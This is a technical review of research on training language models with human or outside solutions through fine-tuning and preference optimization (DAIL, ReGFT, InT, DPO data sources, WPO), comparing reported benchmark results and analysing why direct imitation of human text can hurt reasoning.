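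The student has less influence than this procedure suggests. Its proposed token is kept only if the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, and at most one token can meet this threshold at each position. If the teacher gives that token 0.85 and the student gives it 0.9, the rule picks it with probability $0.9+0.1\times0.85=0.985$. If no token meets the threshold, the token is always sampled from the teacher. The rule therefore mostly filters out the teacher's less likely choices. Compared with sampling from the teacher alone, it improved the results for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B and slightly worsened them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

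Showing the teacher the solution has a side effect. The teacher knows where the argument is going, so it sometimes leaps to a known result instead of deriving it. To discourage this, DAIL uses another frozen copy that sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the solution, which makes it especially prone to such leaps. Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher's distribution over the next token and $\pi_N$ the distribution of the copy that sees only the list. The loss sums the following over all positions in the rewritten solution:

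$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)-\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_N).$$

The first term pulls the student toward the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the copy that leaps. For a single position, the distribution that minimizes the loss is

$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_N^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Mendes and colleagues use $\gamma=0.1$, which makes the push weak. Suppose the next token either starts a derivation or skips to the result. If the teacher skips with probability 40% and the other copy with probability 90%, the best student still skips 33% of the time.

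### Results on unsolved problems

The first of two training sets contains 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed all 32 attempts at each problem. The solutions come from a community wiki, and the teacher sees all the solutions to a problem at once. The second set contains the 669 olympiad proofs, which Mendes and colleagues used to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

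The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of competition problems.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@1 | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 | BeyondAIME, pass@128 | AIME 2024–25, pass@1 | AIME 2024–25, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 33.5% | 4.1% | 41.0% | 9.8% | 51.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4% | 37.8% | 4.3% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 63.3% |
| GRPO on the same 417 problems | 7.7% | 32.8% | 4.2% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 53.3% |
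| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 7.7% | 27.8% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 41.7% |

With 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with DAIL solved more problems than the untrained model: 17 more of the 400 in IMO-AnswerBench, five more of the 100 in BeyondAIME and seven more of the 60 in AIME. With a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of the three. DAIL thus increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve but did not improve its typical answer. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues found that preference training on a model's own samples raised pass@k only for small k.

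Two simpler methods that used the same problems left the model less accurate than before training: SFT on the raw human solutions, and STaR, in which the model explains the final answer without seeing a solution. SFT did raise accuracy on the training problems, so the model had learned something from the human solutions that did not transfer.

Plain SFT on the rewritten solutions also gave high accuracy on the training problems but did worse on new ones than DAIL's loss. In an ablation of that loss's two terms on BeyondAIME, matching the teacher's distribution raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and adding the penalty on leaps raised it to 46%. The gain from the penalty amounts to two problems, which is too few to tell from chance.

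DAIL also needs a capable model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 24% of BeyondAIME within 128 attempts both before and after training. A version of the same size that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 45% to 57%.

After training on the proofs, the Qwen3 models solved about as many problems as before with half as many tokens. Mendes and colleagues measured this with reasoning cut off after 512 to 4,096 tokens, which favors direct arguments. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that SFT on shortened reasoning severely hurt a model that normally wrote about 12,000 tokens, so the gain may not hold at full length.

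### Reasoning from part of the solution

Withholding the end of the human solution makes it harder for the model to copy. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show the model the first 80% of the solution's sentences, which usually leaves out the final answer, and ask it to solve the problem from the beginning. Their method, ReGFT, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.

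Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 64 solutions for each of the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level dataset. It solved 68.6% of the problems at least once without guidance from the human solutions, and 70.8% with it. With guidance, the model solved about 260 problems it had missed without it, but missed about 160 it had previously solved. A second round of unguided sampling would also have solved some new problems, so not all of the 260 required the human solutions.

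Wu and colleagues then ran SFT on correct samples of both kinds, using only problems that the model solved in less than a quarter of its attempts. They followed this with reinforcement learning using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| SFT beforehand | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% → 67.1% | 46.7% → 60.5% | 30.5% → 39.8% |
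| Unguided correct samples | 62.1% → 68.3% | 46.8% → 60.8% | 31.3% → 38.3% |
| Unguided and guided correct samples (ReGFT) | 60.0% → 70.0% | 47.8% → 61.6% | 31.3% → 40.3% |

Adding the guided samples improved the final score on all three tests, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. However, each AIME has only 30 problems, so a two-point gain there is less than one problem.

When Wu and colleagues ran SFT on the raw human solutions instead, accuracy was substantially lower than with ReGFT, although the raw solutions contained everything the guided samples drew on, as well as the final answer. Accuracy was still substantially lower after reinforcement learning, even though that stage trains on the model's own samples.

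### How much damage direct imitation does

Mendes and colleagues cite *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that imitating expert solutions severely damages reasoning. *InT* also starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but its training problems are harder than ReGFT's because the model had failed each one in at least 64 attempts. Every run in the table except the first ends with 400 steps of GRPO. The four tests are IMO-AnswerBench, a November 2025 competition and two other sets of olympiad-level problems.

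| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four tests | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| GRPO alone | 23.5% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| SFT on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| SFT on whole rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| SFT on single corrected steps (InT), then GRPO | 25.6% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

Yang and colleagues report different averages because they count the training problems as a fifth benchmark. By that measure, the model scored 21.2% before training, 20.8% after SFT on reference solutions and GRPO, 28.3% after GRPO alone and 33.7% with InT. The damage is clearer when the training problems are left out, since SFT on reference solutions then put the model almost four points below its starting point and 11 points below GRPO alone. It also raised accuracy on the training problems higher than GRPO alone did,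 which suggests memorization.

Yang and colleagues measured how probable each kind of text was under the original model. The InT texts were the most probable, followed in order by the whole rewritten solutions, DeepSeek-R1 outputs and the reference solutions. Accuracy after SFT followed nearly the same order. They note that this correlation need not be causal, and the texts also differed in length and content. Not all the reference solutions were human-written, since Gemini wrote the ones missing from the datasets.

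Their explanation is that SFT has to move probability from the model's likely tokens to unlikely ones. If training stops early, probability is spread over both, so the model's choices become more random and reinforcement learning starts from erratic samples. Yang and colleagues observed this as a rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If training continues until entropy is low again, it overwrites reasoning habits that worked, which also gives reinforcement learning a poor starting point.

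### One corrected step instead of a whole solution

In the table, SFT on whole rewritten solutions did much better than SFT on the reference solutions, but worse than using no solutions at all. ReGFT used the same model and had a small gain. It kept guided samples only if their answers were right, mixed them with unguided ones, and included problems that the model could sometimes solve. Any of these differences might explain the better outcome.

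InT (intervention training) uses the human solution to correct the model's own attempt. The model compares its failed attempt with the solution, finds the first serious mistake and writes one step to replace it. SFT then trains the model on the attempt up to the mistake, followed by the new step. The new step is usually under 200 tokens, while the attempts average nearly 7,000.

One problem asks how few distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms an infinite sequence of integers can have if it never settles into repetition. The model assumed that finitely many blocks would force the sequence to repeat, so it concluded that the number must be infinite. The replacement step suggests a sequence of zeros and ones instead.

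Yang and colleagues tested such steps on 334 problems that the model had failed in 128 attempts. The model solved 29 of them at least once in 32 attempts when it continued from its original mistake, and 80 when it continued from the replacement step. It solved only 47 when it had written the replacement step without seeing the reference solution, so the human solutions contributed useful mathematics even though none of their wording entered the training text.

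Training on the rest of the corrected solution did not help. On 235 other problems, a model trained on the attempt and the new step solved 202. When training also included the continuation to the right answer, the number fell to 111. Yang and colleagues think that imitating the continuation narrows what the model explores later.

### Using the human text only as a last resort

A dataset can also mix sources according to difficulty. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own solution if at least one of ten samples is correct. Otherwise, the model is given the dataset's solution and has ten tries to retell it in its own words. The original solution enters the training set only if those tries also fail. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of about 48,000 problems ended up with a self-sample, 24% with a retelling and 16% with the original. The table gives average accuracy on five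 mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| SFT on the mixture | 30.3% | 19.1% |

Self-samples were far more probable than the dataset solutions they replaced. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their average log-likelihood was −83, compared with −184 for the dataset solutions to the same problems. Retelling raised the average log-likelihood much less, from −281 to −259.

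That small change may understate the effect of rewriting, because total log-probability falls as a text gets longer. A rewrite four times as long as the human solution can have about the same total even though its tokens are fairly probable, because the human solution's total comes mostly from a few very unlikely tokens.

Training can also reduce the influence of unlikely tokens without changing the text. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), an earlier variant of SFT, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$. The gradient on its logit then has size $p(1-p)$, so very unlikely tokens no longer get the largest gradients. On the dataset's original solutions, DFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 36.6%, well above its score after SFT on the mixture. DFT on the mixture reached 42.0%, so rewriting still helped.

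*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on DFT. It keeps the expert text but gives it more weight on problems where the model's samples fail and less where they succeed, and it adds the correct samples to the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5% on six benchmarks after SFT, 24.2% after DFT and 27.7% after RASFT. Without the factor $p$, which reduces the training push on unlikely tokens, RASFT reached only 14.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from this factor, while reweighting the expert text and adding the model's correct samples contributed about 3.5 points. A drawback is that the factor also suppresses unlikely tokens that carry a new idea.

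*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* adjusts how much of a reference solution the model sees during reinforcement learning. After each epoch in which every unguided attempt at a problem fails, it reveals a longer opening portion of the solution. It keeps a guided answer only if that answer scores higher than every unguided one, then trains the model on it without the hint. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% with GRPO and 21.8% with HINT, the best of the other methods that use outside guidance.

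In the same paper's simulation, a run that imitated the reference solutions directly got only 12.8% of hard problems right, far fewer than the full method. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of human wording, because the simulated references were deliberately wrong on three of eight kinds of difficult decision. Each hard problem involved four such decisions, so if the kinds were independent, only $(5/8)^4\approx15\%$ of hard problems would avoid all the errors, which is close to the observed result.

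### Forced derivations

A model that already knows the correct answer can distort its reasoning to reach it. Mendes and colleagues call this a "rationalization shortcut". In one of their examples, the model derives a number with an irrational part, ignores that part and so gets the correct answer.

Checking the final answer is much less effective at filtering out faulty solutions when the model rewrites a human solution than when it writes its own. Suppose 30% of the model's arguments are faulty, and sound arguments reach the right answer 95% of the time. If faulty arguments reach it 5% of the time when the model works alone, about 2% of the solutions that pass the check are faulty. If faulty arguments reach it 90% of the time because the model has seen the answer, 29% of the solutions that pass are faulty.

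ReGFT hides the final answer, the most obvious result for the model to aim for, but the model can still contrive its reasoning to reach an intermediate result. InT uses a stricter test, adding a replacement step to the training set only if the model can finish the problem from that step, without the reference solution, in at least one of 32 attempts.

Even this test can fail if the step reveals too much. Yang and colleagues discard steps that contain the final answer, but the step in the sequence problem mentions a sequence with exactly $k+1$ distinct blocks of length $k$. For $k=2025$ that gives 2,026, the correct answer. The step passed the model's own check for revealing the answer because the number itself does not appear in it. Continuing successfully from there requires little more than substitution.

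Forced steps are hardest to detect in proofs, which have no final answer to check and are where human solutions are most valuable. DAIL's loss discourages leaps in general but does not verify any particular step, so a person or a separate grader would have to read the rewritten proof.

### From rewritten solutions to preference pairs

None of these methods trains with plain DPO on preference pairs. DAIL comes closest because its loss pushes the model away from something, though that is a distribution over next tokens rather than a wrong answer. None of the papers compares a gold solution with its rewrite as the chosen answer while keeping the rejected answer the same.

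The evidence on direct imitation is most relevant to the two measures meant to protect gold solutions in DPO, SFT beforehand and an NLL term, because both train the model to reproduce the chosen text. SFT on reference solutions harmed Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning did not undo the harm. It is a fairly safe inference that the same SFT before DPO would also lower such a model's accuracy. Rewritten solutions would make both measures less risky, since the model would be imitating text close to its own.

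It is less certain that a rewrite makes a better chosen answer in the DPO loss itself. Because a rewrite has fewer unlikely tokens, less of the margin should come from wording. Zhou and colleagues' DPO experiments also suggest a benefit, with explanations written by the model beating human solutions in seven of eight comparisons. However, the model wrote those explanations from the final answer alone, and the experiments used easier problems and smaller models.

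Because the model writes both answers, rewriting makes style a weaker cue to authorship, but it doesn't remove the cue entirely. A solution written with a reference in view may contain less searching and fewer expressions of doubt than the rejected attempt. DPO could train the model to prefer answers with these traits, and the model would then stop checking its work on problems where it has no reference. Making the two answers more similar also brings back the risk of likelihood displacement, which a gold solution's different wording tends to reduce.

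InT's data would fit preference training with almost no change. The prompt would include the correct steps before the mistake, the replacement step would be the chosen text, and the original mistake would be the rejected text. Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO uses pairs of this form, but its corrections come from repeated sampling, which fails when the model never finds the right answer. InT's steps could supply some of those missing corrections. Yang and colleagues used them only for SFT, so whether contrasting them with the mistakes would help is untested.

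Applying Zhao and colleagues' order of preference takes more care in DPO than in SFT. Their mixture uses the original human text only for the hardest problems, so in preference pairs only those problems would set a human-written answer against one written by the model. The model could learn the human author's style from these pairs, which were meant to teach it new mathematics. Leaving those problems out, or using their solutions only for SFT, would avoid this but would give up the contrast with the model's mistakes.

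Rewriting a human proof supplies only the chosen response in a preference pair. DAIL can train on the rewritten proof without knowing whether the model's own attempt was wrong, but DPO also needs an incorrect proof to reject. Without a reliable grader, some of the rejected proofs would be correct.

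## Chat data: when responses from outside the model help

Most of the evidence in favour of a model's own text comes from problems with a checkable answer. The best evidence for outside text comes from chat. A request for travel advice has no single right answer, so a better one is nearly always possible, and a stronger model can often write it. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 requests against answers by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval scores below are win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

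### Chosen quality and rejected quality

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers. They start from the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers, $\pi_l$ that of rejected answers, and the two are drawn independently, this policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

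This extends SPIN's formula to rejected answers from any source. When $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, it reduces to $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues infer from this that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. They argue that changing the rejected answers matters less if the change affects only texts that rarely appear among the chosen answers.

To test this, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through SFT but not preference training. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with answers by many models, and used a reward model to rank the five from best to worst.

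| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points, while varying the rejected answers changed it by only three. The rejected answers covered a wider range of reward scores, so the larger effect of the chosen answers can't be explained by their having varied more. In another experiment, improving the chosen answers while keeping the same quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added 7 to 9 points, but widening the gap with the chosen answers unchanged added about one.

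On GSM8K the asymmetry disappears. Scores vary by 1.8 points across the chosen tiers and by 1.8 across the rejected tiers, and each has a standard error of about 1.1.

Pan and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect on AlpacaEval with Open Assistant 2. Volunteers wrote the dataset's original answers, but the researchers added model-written answers to the pool, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship.

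### Fixed chosen answers and fresh mistakes

The same paper analyses a setting close to the one with gold solutions, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

While margins are small, all pairs have nearly the same weight, so the downward pushes on the rejected answers cancel out on average. DPO then reduces to SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and 79.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as plain SFT on the chosen answers, which scored 35.8% and 79.5%.

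In mathematics, the rejected set usually contains only samples that an answer checker has marked wrong, so the downward pushes on them no longer cancel. If $J$ is the probability that the policy solves the problem, the average gradient over wrong samples is $-\nabla J/(1-J)$. Pushing those samples down therefore raises $J$ directly, in addition to the SFT effect. But $\nabla J$ shrinks along with $J$. When the model almost never solves a problem, the checker removes almost no samples, and training again amounts to SFT on the chosen answer.

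Pang and colleagues add gold solutions for those problems. With fresh rejected samples, DPO on these problems would begin by imitating the human text, which harmed the stronger reasoning models in the SFT experiments. This approximation gets worse as the margin grows, and it doesn't apply when the rejected responses are a fixed set of old mistakes.

### Gains from weaker models' answers

The chosen answers limit the model less strictly than Pan and colleagues suggest. With a small $\beta$, training can exaggerate a slight difference between chosen and rejected answers, as in SPIN. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote four. After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected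 answer had two, it wrote 81, making almost every word a heading.

The same effect can improve a model's performance at mathematics. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which a small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. They did not check which answer in each pair was better.

| Chosen over rejected | MATH | GSM8K | Average of 11 benchmarks |
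|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 31.2% | 76.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9% | 79.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 40.9% | 81.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 42.6% | 83.4% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3's preference data | 42.6% | 84.2% | 63.0% |

The last row used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, graded by GPT-4o. The gains on MATH are unsurprising because all three small models that wrote the chosen answers were better at MATH than the model being trained. But Llama-3.2-3B scores only 75.7% on GSM8K, and training on its answers still added 5.5 points.

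Training on outside text with DPO can therefore improve a model's math performance, even when the text comes from a model no better than the one being trained. But both answers in each pair came from closely related models, so they probably differed more in quality than in style. A human-written gold solution differs from the model's own mistake in both quality and style.

Geng and colleagues also found that making the chosen answers much better than the model's own added little to the average score. The model ended up worse than before training when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both answers fell during those runs, and the researchers suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. Pan and colleagues used the same starting model, and their results differ mostly because of the measure. The large benefit of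 better chosen answers appeared on AlpacaEval, while better chosen answers barely changed GSM8K scores in either study.

### Which models gain from their own pairs

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared outside and on-policy pairs across five models. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval scores after one round of DPO. The last column is the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the starting model's own answer to an outside one.

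| Starting model | Before | Outside pairs | Own pairs | Own answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on own pairs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
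| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

On-policy pairs were clearly better for Llama-3 and clearly worse for Zephyr, which SPIN also started from. They lowered the scores of the three weakest models, but those drops are small enough to be due to chance.

Starting with a round on outside pairs also helped Zephyr but hurt Llama-3. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on outside pairs and then its own, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own pairs. Llama-3 reached 40.6% with outside pairs first and 44.5% with two rounds on its own.

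Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about what people prefer and needs varied pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good answers and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were less varied than UltraFeedback's but of higher quality. In the first round, Zephyr reached only 13.5% with the Llama-3 pairs, compared with 20.8% with UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama-3 pairs brought it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback. Both sets came from outside the model, so being off-policy can't by itself explain the reversal.

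They measure variety by the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers in a pair. UltraFeedback usually pairs answers from two different models, so the answers may also differ more in quality. A weak model might simply need that larger difference in quality, which would fit the results of Geng and colleagues.

### A test for the stage

To tell which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues compare each of its two answers to a prompt with each of the two outside answers. If the outside answers win more of these comparisons than the model's answers over 2,000 prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on outside pairs. Otherwise it should train on pairs of its own answers. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of training.

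The recommended source was the better one in every row of the table except the fourth. In that row, PairRM preferred Zephyr's own answers 58% of the time, but outside pairs helped more. When a version of GPT-4 judged the answers, Zephyr's own won only 46% of the time, so the recommendation depends on the judge.

The test is essentially a rule to train on whichever source writes better answers. In mathematics, with an answer checker as the judge, a model that solves 20% of its attempts would lose to the gold solution in 80% of comparisons and tie in the rest, so following the rule would mean training on gold solutions throughout. But 30 samples from that model would contain a correct one 99.9% of the time. The gold solution should therefore be compared with the model's best verified sample, which makes most problems a tie.

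### Weighting pairs by their probability

Weighted preference optimization (WPO) keeps the outside pairs but gives less weight to improbable ones. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derive it by imagining that the current policy samples pairs at random and keeps only those that happen to be in the dataset. Each pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Whole answers have extremely small probabilities, so WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

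$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad w(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin, and no gradient flows through the weights. The default version also divides each token's probability by $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled at that position. This brings the weight of the model's own samples close to 1 even when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

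The experiments used UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from outside the model, and a mixed dataset. For the mixed dataset, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and graded all six. Either answer in a pair could therefore come from the model or from GPT-4-turbo.

| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K |
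|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.5% | 26.0% | 38.9% | 75.8% |
| Outside pairs, DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% | 30.2% | 74.7% |
| Outside pairs, WPO | 24.4% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 72.0% |
| Mixed pairs, DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 75.1% |
| Mixed pairs, WPO | 42.0% | 45.8% | 30.7% | 66.7% |

WPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons, and mixed data beat outside data by a wide margin. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights do not properly correct for off-policy data, but reports that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

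GSM8K accuracy fell in every run, by nine points in the Llama-3 run that scored highest on AlpacaEval, so a higher chat score doesn't guarantee better mathematics. Chat data doesn't always have this effect, since Pan and colleagues improved GSM8K with prompts from the same dataset. They used a different starting model and $\beta=0.1$, while the WPO experiments used 0.01, which restrains the policy much less.

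### What WPO would do to a gold solution

At the averages that Yan and colleagues measured on MATH, $w$ is 0.24 for a human solution and 0.70 for a self-sample. A pair of the gold solution and the model's own mistake has a weight of $0.24\times0.70\approx0.17$. Replacing the gold solution with a verified self-sample raises the weight to $0.70\times0.70\approx0.49$, so the gold pair counts about a third as much. A very improbable solution, with an average log-probability of −3 per token, would count about 7% as much as the self-sample.

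The length normalization makes a large difference. Without it, a 160-token gold solution at −1.43 per token would have about $10^{-49}$ times the weight of a 320-token self-sample at −0.36, and would have virtually no effect on training.

WPO reduces the influence of a gold solution without changing what the model learns from it, because the weight applies equally to all tokens in the pair and the unlikely ones still dominate the gradient. Dynamic fine-tuning instead reduces the gradient from each unlikely token separately. If every pair contains a gold solution, WPO's reduction may have little effect, because the widely used Adam optimizer rescales gradients and largely cancels a uniform change. In a dataset like Pang and colleagues', WPO would shift training away from the unsolved problems that the gold solutions were meant to cover.

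### Whether the chosen answer needs to be on-policy

Results from two variants of WPO make down-weighting gold solutions harder to justify. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues weighted pairs by the rejected answer's probability alone and got about the same results as with full WPO. Weighting by the chosen answer's probability alone did worse than full WPO, and in most settings worse than plain DPO. They conclude that the rejected answer should be on-policy, but that this matters less for the chosen one. With rejected-only weighting, a pair that sets a gold solution against the model's own mistake would get the same weight as one that sets a self-sampled solution against that mistake.

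The mixing experiments by Pan and colleagues also support this. For 10% of the prompts, they had Tülu generate eight answers and replaced the rejected answer with the best of them. If that answer outscored the outside chosen answer, the two swapped roles. With the best outside answers as the chosen ones, AlpacaEval rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and GSM8K from 80.8% to 82.2%. Raising the share of prompts to 20% brought no further improvement.

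They report smaller gains when the chosen answers are poorer and conclude that on-policy data can't make up for poor answers. However, the baseline in that comparison uses the low tier's scores, while the mixtures used chosen answers from the medium tier. Compared with the medium tier's scores, GSM8K rose by 1.4 points, as much as with the best answers.

This is the strongest evidence for pairing chosen answers from outside the model with the model's own rejected ones, as happens when a gold solution is paired with a self-sampled mistake. But most of the chosen answers here came from other language models, whose writing is probably closer to Tülu's than a textbook's is. When Yan and colleagues paired human solutions with the model's own rejected answers in mathematics, the larger model's score fell by eight points on one of two tests.

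### From chat to mathematics and code

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either UltraFeedback's outside pairs or pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompts. Training on the model's own answers led to higher AlpacaEval win rates on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while training on the outside pairs led to higher win rates on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). These differences are rough because each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 requests and a language model judged the answers without checking them against a solution.

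An even mixture of outside pairs and the model's own pairs gave the best overall result, 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.9% for outside pairs alone and 27.3% for own pairs alone. Li and Khashabi also tried to get the variety of outside data from the model itself, by raising the sampling temperature or prompting for different answers. Both methods made the answers worse, and training on them gave lower scores than the mixture.

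The difference between chat and mathematics is consistent with how much the chosen answer can improve on the model's own. Before training, Mistral-7B won 9.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4-turbo, so an outside answer could be better than its own in almost every respect. In mathematics, a gold solution and a verified self-sample both reach the right answer. The gold solution may be more rigorous, and some self-samples contain faulty steps, but the difference in quality is much smaller, and the gold solution's unfamiliar wording is still a disadvantage.

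Code falls somewhere in between, because programs that pass the same tests can still differ in speed and readability.

When the model has no correct sample, the chat argument applies in full, because the outside solution is better than any of the model's samples. Human solutions did help on MATH's hardest level, but they were used for SFT alongside GRPO, not in preference pairs.
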